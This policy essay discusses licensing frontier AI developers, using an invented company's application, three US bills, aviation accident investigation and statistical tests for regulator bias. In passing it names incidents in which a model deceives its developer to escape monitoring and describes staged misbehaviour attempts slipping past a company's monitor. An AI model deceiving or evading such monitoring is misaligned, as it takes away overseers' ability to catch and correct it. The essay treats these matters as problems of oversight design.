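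After the decision, inspectors compare the company's records with its licence and investigate incidents. The July FRONTIER Act would require incident reports within 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier proposal, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Three of its four types of critical incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. A licence needs this kind of rule because it may be too late to change the conditions once a model has done harm. The regulator could choose some inspections at random so that it could not simply inspect its rivals more often.

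The first licences should be short, perhaps a year, because the evidence behind them will go out of date quickly. The FRONTIER Act's grounds for revoking an auditor's licence would also work for developers. They include submitting a misleading plan, failing to follow a plan, and using methods that new technology has made obsolete. The regulator could abuse the last ground by calling a rival's safety method obsolete as soon as its own laboratory adopted a new one, so it should first have to show that the old method has failed.

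### One application from start to finish

Larkfield, an invented company, applies to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the same run as in the earlier auditing example. Training takes 174 days on its 200,000 chips and costs about $3.3 billion at $4 per chip-hour. The table shows what the application costs the regulator. The staffing figures are invented, and the test costs use the earlier assumptions, including 20% extra for monitoring.

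| Stage | Staff | Person-weeks | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | 2 people for 2 weeks | 4 | None |
| Review the safety case and inspect the site | 9 people for 8 weeks | 72 | None |
| Monitor training | 2 people for 27 weeks | 54 | None |
| Test the model halfway through | 10 people for 2 weeks | 20 | 5,000 chips for 10 days, $5.8 million |
| Test the finished model | 10 people for 6 weeks | 60 | 5,000 chips for 30 days, $17.3 million |
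| Write the decisions | 4 people for 5 weeks | 20 | None |

The total is 230 person-weeks, or about five years of one person's work. At $300,000 a year this costs $1.5 million, which brings the cost of the whole review to about $24.5 million. Larkfield pays that as a fee when it applies. The regulator keeps the fee even if it refuses the licence, so it gains nothing by approving.

Larkfield argues in its safety case that the model will be unable to automate AI research, and predicts that it will complete fewer than 20 of the regulator's 40 secret tasks. The reviewers object that the case does not explain what would happen if this prediction were wrong. Larkfield adds a second argument, that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Two reviewers from the old laboratory want Larkfield to install the laboratory's detectors. The deciding panel rejects this because Larkfield's system caught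 all 300 staged attempts at misbehaviour when tested on an earlier model. After twelve weeks, the company gets a licence to train the model, but not to use or release it.

Halfway through, Larkfield pauses for two weeks and the model completes 13 tasks, so training continues. The finished model completes 24. With only 40 tasks, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the model's true success rate could be below half. Under the published criteria, a score of 20 or more is a fail whatever the margin. Without that rule, a biased regulator could fail a rival on its score but use the margin of error to excuse its own laboratory.

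The first argument has now failed, and the second is weaker because two of 300 new staged attempts get past the monitor. The observed rate is below 1%, but the regulator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 2%. It refuses a general release and instead grants a one-year licence to serve 500 vetted customers, with the weights kept in the data centre and AI research blocked. The ban on research also applies to Larkfield's own engineers, who might otherwise use the model to build its successor. Larkfield can apply again when it has improved the monitor. The process has taken about 47 weeks, including training.

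If Larkfield's chips stood idle during the two-week pause, it lost about $269 million, eleven times the fee, and each further day would have cost another $19 million. A regulator could seriously harm a rival by taking four weeks over the halfway test instead of two. It could let training continue while it tested a copy of the model, but only if the early scores were well below the limit, because the model would keep improving.

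### Three bills before the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three US bills to regulate frontier AI, two of which were new in December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises the July bill, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

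| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control | Approval before a model's release | Outside assessment, with no binding federal safety standards | Government safety standards, with power to block a release |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Sponsors | One Democrat | Democrats | Two Democrats and one Republican |

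MONITOR is closest to the licensing procedure described here, but it requires approval only for release. By the time a company seeks that approval, it has trained the model and may have used it internally for months. The SAFE AI draft would have evaluators test models before internal use as well, which would better suit a model like Larkfield's.

FRONTIER reverses the usual arrangement by licensing the auditors. In the July text, an applicant must submit a plan listing its tests, its methods and its staff's qualifications. The regulator must find the applicant independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate. An auditor can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be unsafe, unless it had found the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This gives auditors a good reason to report problems. But a converted regulator with a laboratory could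 still favour its own methods by licensing only auditors that used them. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy association IAPP, notes that an earlier draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto.

The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to test, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But it would need money, and IAPP reports that the earlier draft offered the government's AI centre $100 million a year. At Larkfield's costs, that would pay for about four applications a year if the centre did nothing else.

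The campaign group ARI (2026) and other organisations asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by government instead of companies. Industry critics said a bipartisan bill with licensed auditors could endanger entrepreneurs' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That bill's penalty was $1 million per violation, which is what Larkfield's chips would cost in 75 minutes. The SAFE AI sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

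The SAFE AI draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of its research. As Hashim and colleagues note, this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. This power could be very valuable for safety, but it would be the most dangerous one to give a regulator that has its own laboratory, because the regulator could legally keep every rival's models behind its own. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall to about a fifth in that time.

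### Whether licensing protects large firms

A common objection to licensing is that it entrenches large firms. Large firms can spread the cost of lawyers, security and testing over more income, and they have the staff to help write the standards. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites dropped some of their outside technology suppliers, especially small ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. That law required no licence, so a licensing law might have a larger effect.

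Supporters reply that frontier rules apply only to companies that are already rich. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, said it focused on "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Larkfield's fee, only 0.7% of the cost of the training run, supports his point.

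This reply is weaker if the threshold follows capability, as safety requires. A run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.1 billion at the assumed price, so the same $24.5 million fee would be about 2% of that. If efficiency triples each year, a company could reach the same capability two years later for about $123 million, and the fee would be 20% of the cost. If the threshold stayed at 10^27, that company would pay nothing, but the regulator would not review its model. The regulator therefore cannot rely on the threshold to protect small firms.

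The regulator could instead charge in proportion to computation. At Larkfield's rate, the smaller company would pay about $0.9 million, and the larger licensees would cover the rest. The company would still have to pay for security and for its safety case. The regulator could help by publishing the consortium's safety tools and a model safety case. Applicants would then tend to copy the consortium's methods, because they would know that these would pass.

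Licensing could still be an improvement on the earlier monopoly, because a market with four protected companies is less concentrated. A fifth company would be at a disadvantage, because it would compete with the consortium's old laboratory and four rivals with a head start.

British bank licensing offers one way to help later entrants. Metro Bank, which opened in 2010, was the first new high-street bank in Britain in more than a century. In 2013 regulators began to offer new banks a restricted licence, which let them open on a small scale while they raised money and finished building their systems. Monzo and Starling both started this way. An AI regulator could similarly license a newcomer for smaller training runs at first, then raise the limit as its security and monitoring passed inspection. The newcomer would have something to show investors before it had to pay for a full review.

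## Checking the regulator and judging whether the conversion worked

An AI company that felt mistreated could not compare its regulator with those of other countries, as a bank can, because the converted regulator would be the only one of its kind. Most people able to question the regulator's technical judgement would work for it or for its licensees.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* addressed the same problem by suggesting that a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the proposed Atomic Development Authority much as congressional committees and the budget office oversee US agencies. Such overseers don't need to be physicists to ask for documents and question the budget. But the AI consortium's overseers might also be shareholders in its laboratory, and few of them could tell whether a refusal on technical grounds was justified. The states would therefore need several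 narrower checks.

### Appeals to a tribunal with technical experts

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) can order manufacturers to provide safety data on their chemicals, and companies can appeal to its Board of Appeal. According to ECHA, a chairman, a lawyer and a technical expert hear each case, so a company can dispute the science as well as the procedure. The National Law Review reported that the board annulled several decisions in 2016 because ECHA had demanded information about "nanoforms" and other forms of a substance without clearly defining the terms. An AI company might have the same complaint if it had to prove that its model could not "meaningfully automate" research.

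The Board of Appeal is part of the agency it judges, and the agency's management board appoints its members. In ECHA's *Annual report from the Chairman of the Board of Appeal* (2021), the chairman says that some critics find the board too strict with the agency and others too lenient. Both complaints had reached the EU's courts, which can review the board's decisions. An international AI regulator might have no court above it, so its tribunal should be outside the organisation from the start.

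A tribunal can correct wrongful refusals and unreasonable conditions. It will miss most wrongful approvals, because companies don't appeal against their own approvals. It will also miss delays unless the treaty counts a missed deadline as a refusal. The states could let governments and other licensees appeal against approvals, including those of the laboratory's own models, though some rivals would use this right only to cause delay.

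### Accident investigation in US aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regulates American aviation and operates air traffic control. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. The United States took nearly fifty years to settle on this arrangement.

According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, from 1926 the Commerce Department had to both promote aviation and investigate crashes, even if the findings embarrassed it. Congress created a separate Air Safety Board in 1938, but two years later President Roosevelt abolished it and gave its work to the board that wrote the safety rules. In *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans*, Roosevelt (1940) argued that the Air Safety Board was "helpless" to prevent the next accident, whereas a rule-maker could act on its own findings immediately.

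Congress separated accident investigation from regulation again in 1967 by setting up the NTSB, but it left the agency inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. In 1974 it moved the NTSB out, reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" of every other agency, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*.

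The history of the DC-10 airliner supports both sides of this argument. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the crew landed safely. The NTSB asked the FAA to require a door that nobody could close without locking it, and vents to protect the floor. The FAA says it drafted a mandatory order but never released it, because the manufacturer proposed to issue instructions to airlines instead. In March 1974 a Turkish DC-10 lost its door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA issued its first mandatory order three days later. NTSB (1974) replied that the order still did not fully meet its 1972 recommendation.

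Roosevelt was right that an investigator without power can be ignored, but the FAA had the power to act and chose not to. The NTSB's recommendations at least left a record of what the FAA had known.

Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 closed NTSB recommendations, a figure that excludes those still open. The NTSB has called 17 times since 2006 for aircraft to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's positions, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026).

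An airliner without that equipment collided with an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blamed both the Army and the FAA. The FAA's helicopter route passed directly beneath the path of landing airliners. The agency failed to analyse its data on repeated close encounters properly or to act on warnings from its own controllers. Investigators also found that air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising concerns. The FAA probably would not have published such findings about itself.

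The FAA closed part of the route and restricted the use of two runways. But six months after the investigation ended, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that many serious safety gaps remained. Carter (2026) reported in *NTSB chief presses for safety fixes before Army resumes flights near DCA* that Homendy was still pressing for changes in November, when the Army was planning to resume practice flights nearby.

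The NTSB itself has become less independent. In May 2025 the White House dismissed one of its members, Alvin Brown, by email without giving a reason. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let the president remove the heads of most independent agencies at will, though it treated the Federal Reserve differently, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). A district court dismissed Brown's case in October because of that ruling, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. An AI investigator would be similarly vulnerable if the states that controlled the regulator could also dismiss the investigator's members. The treaty could require a court to approve any dismissal.

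AI investigators would also have less physical evidence. A crashed aircraft leaves wreckage, but a developer can delete logs or retrain the model. The investigator would need the right to order a developer to preserve the logs and the model as soon as an incident occurred. It would also have to hear about incidents, and the United States still had no central database of them in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Because the first catastrophic accident might be irreversible, the investigator should work mostly on near misses.

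### Recusal, funding and published reasons

Recusal means that officials stay out of decisions in which they have an interest. US ethics rules generally keep federal officials out of matters involving a company they worked for in the previous year. A recusal rule would stop an inspector from reviewing a company that had just offered her a job. It would do little about the five conflicts of interest described earlier, because most of them involve the whole organisation. If the regulator kept its laboratory, every official would have the same employer as the laboratory's applicants, so someone outside the regulator would have to decide the laboratory's applications.

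Disclosure can reveal favours between departments. The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* contains rules for the regional telephone companies that emerged from the break-up of the Bell system. To enter certain new businesses, a company had to use an affiliate with its own officers and staff. The two had to put their dealings in writing and let the public inspect them. Every two years, the company also had to pay for an independent audit whose results were public. A converted regulator could similarly publish every transfer of staff, chips or information between its licensing department and its laboratory, but these records would miss information shared in informal conversations.

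Those who fund an investigator or regulator can influence it without giving an order. Until a reform in 1975, the NTSB's funding passed through the department it investigated, as the reference article *National Transportation Safety Board* explains. The IAEA relies mainly on contributions that its member states owe under an agreed scale. The companies it inspects therefore can't deprive it of money, as Intelsat nearly did to its supervisor, but a large member state can still pay late. If five licensees shared a $500 million budget equally, one company could withhold $100 million. The states could instead guarantee the budget three years ahead and recover part of it through a levy on the whole industry. Any profits from the laboratory should go to the states, so that the regulator's budget doesn't depend on how much the laboratory earns.

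If the regulator publishes its reasons, outsiders can notice when it treats two similar applications differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long published its reviews of the drugs it approves, but began publishing its refusal letters only in 2025. For AI, refusals matter at least as much as approvals, because a regulator would hurt its rivals by refusing their applications. Even full publication has limits, because officials can write respectable reasons for a decision they made on other grounds.

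### Outside review of the laboratory's models

None of these checks would reliably catch a dangerous model from the regulator's own laboratory before release. The US Energy Department had a comparable problem, because it set the safety rules for its own nuclear weapons plants. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts could inspect the plants and send recommendations to the Energy Secretary, who could reject them but had to answer publicly.

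An AI review panel should have more power than that. The laboratory would need the panel's approval before training or releasing a frontier model, under the same published criteria as everyone else. The panel could borrow testers from national bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The panel would catch unusually lenient treatment of the laboratory, but it might miss a flaw in a safety method that both the laboratory and the panel trusted.

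### When secrecy hides bias

A regulator can't publish instructions for stealing a model or getting around its safeguards. But a biased regulator could also cite security to avoid explaining its decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission refused to show the governor of Michigan its experts' doubts about the Detroit reactor. A converted regulator could defend a similar refusal more easily, because some of its secrets would be dangerous to publish.

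The tribunal, the accident investigator and the review panel should therefore see everything, and someone other than the regulator should decide what to remove before publication. The regulator could also publish its full reasons after a year or two, when many technical secrets would be out of date. By then a small company might have gone bankrupt, but officials would at least know that outsiders would eventually read their reasoning.

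An applicant also needs a way to answer evidence it can't see. British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who challenges the government's secret evidence on behalf of the excluded party. Once advocates have seen the evidence, they usually can't discuss it with that party. This would seriously handicap an AI company, whose engineers may be the only people who can explain why a test result is misleading. The tribunal could let one or two of them see the evidence under strict confidentiality, unless it concerned another company's secrets.

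### Ten signs to measure

The ten signs below, unlike the legal index used for telephone regulators, would show how the converted regulator behaves. An outside auditor should collect the figures. Before the regulator grants its first licence, the states should agree on what would trigger an inquiry.

| Sign | What should cause concern | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Days to a decision, for the laboratory and for outsiders | Outsiders wait longer for similar models | Their designs are less familiar |
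| Refusal rates for each | Outsiders fail more often with similar test scores | Their security is worse |
| Requests for more information | Outsiders get many requests that change nothing | New applicants leave more out |
| Share of refusals reversed after an appeal | A high share | Companies appeal only their best cases |
| Staff who leave for a licensee within a year | Many come from the licensing teams | Companies pay far more |
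| Inspections refused or delayed | Nobody pays a penalty | A real dispute over secrets |
| Serious incidents that outsiders find first | The share rises | More outsiders are looking |
| Deliberately planted flaws that inspectors miss | The share rises | The flaws are getting harder |
| Decisions with most of the reasons removed | Outsiders' refusals are the most heavily censored | These cases involve more dangerous abilities |
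| Investigator's recommendations still open after a year | Most concern the regulator itself | The remedy needs new research |

Counting only the decisions a tribunal annuls can understate how often appeals succeed. Companies that appeal to the chemicals agency's board can also succeed because the agency corrects or withdraws its decision, according to ECHA. If an AI tribunal received 20 appeals and annulled 2 refusals, while the regulator reversed another 6 before judgment, the reversal rate would be 40%, not 10%.

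The absence of a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the conversion had worked. If 30 licensed models each ran for a year without one, the states could be 95% confident only that the yearly risk was below about 10% per model (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04), and a 10% risk would be intolerable.

If the laboratory has closed, the states can compare whoever bought its models with everyone else.

### When outsiders wait three times as long

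Suppose the laboratory waits an average of 60 days for a decision and outsiders wait 180. That gap would be a warning by the standard of the American telephone law, which required the regional companies to meet rivals' requests for access "within a period no longer than" they took to serve themselves. Unlike most of the law's other safeguards, this requirement was not due to expire after a few years.

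The averages alone are not enough to tell whether the regulator is biased. In this invented example, the laboratory mostly applies to update models that already have licences, while outsiders mostly submit new designs. The last two columns describe two different regulators that would produce the same averages.

| Type of application | From the laboratory | From outsiders | Even-handed regulator: days for laboratory / outsiders | Biased regulator: days for laboratory / outsiders |
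|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 10 | 6 | 30 / 30 | 50 / 130 |
| New design | 2 | 30 | 210 / 210 | 110 / 190 |
| All applications | 12 | 36 | 60 / 180 | 60 / 180 |

The even-handed regulator treats both groups the same way, and outsiders wait longer only because they submit harder cases. The biased regulator makes outsiders wait 80 days longer than the laboratory for either type of application. If the laboratory had submitted the outsiders' mix of applications to the biased regulator, its average wait would have been 100 days. Harder cases therefore explain 40 days of the 120-day difference, and the other 80 remain unexplained.

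The auditor should check who decided which applications were "new designs", since a biased regulator could put that label on any rival's model. Outside experts could classify the applications again with the applicants' names removed. The auditor should also find out who caused the delay. If outsiders spent 30 of the extra 80 days answering questions, the auditor needs to know how often their answers changed a decision or a licence condition.

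Familiarity might account for some of the rest. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Large companies got faster decisions mainly because officials knew them from earlier applications and because the FDA favoured drugs that were among the first for a disease. Zucker, in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, also found an advantage for early entrants, using 1,080 drugs from 1950 to 2006, and argues that it can arise even without regulatory capture. A former monopolist's laboratory would benefit both from being familiar to officials and from having entered early.

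If outsiders' waits fell sharply by their third or fourth application, familiarity would be a plausible explanation. The delay would still be unfair to newcomers, but the remedy would be early meetings and more staff rather than dismissals.

The auditor can also compare incidents after licensing. If the regulator examines outsiders more strictly, their licensed models should have incidents less often than the laboratory's. Suppose 1 of 30 licensed outside models has a serious incident within a year, compared with 2 of the laboratory's 12. That would fit a lenient review of the laboratory, but if all the models were equally risky, chance would produce a split at least this unfavourable to the laboratory about 19% of the time. Different rates of error can also arise without favouritism. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting show in a theoretical model that when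 companies' testing is short, wrongful approvals are more likely for large firms and wrongful refusals for small ones, and that longer testing reverses the pattern.

The auditor's choice of statistical test also matters. *Balancing the Type I and Type II Error Probabilities* describes a method for comparing how telephone companies served their own customers and their rivals' customers, which balances the risk of a false accusation against the risk of missing real favouritism. *A Single, Powerful, Nonparametric Statistic for Continuous-data Telecommunications Parity Testing* reports that another widely used test could miss worse service entirely under many conditions, and that companies could potentially manipulate it.

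With so few AI applications, a simple ranking may be more informative. If the laboratory's two new designs got the two fastest decisions out of 32, the probability by chance would be 1 in 496. That would justify an inquiry, though the decisions might have been fast because the two designs were unusually simple.

An experiment could separate bias from difficulty more directly. The auditor could give two review teams the same safety case, which neither had seen before, and tell one team that it came from the laboratory and the other that it came from a new company. Two teams might differ by chance, so the auditor would have to repeat this with several safety cases. If the teams that believed they were reviewing a new company's case consistently asked for more evidence, the difficulty of the cases could not explain the difference.
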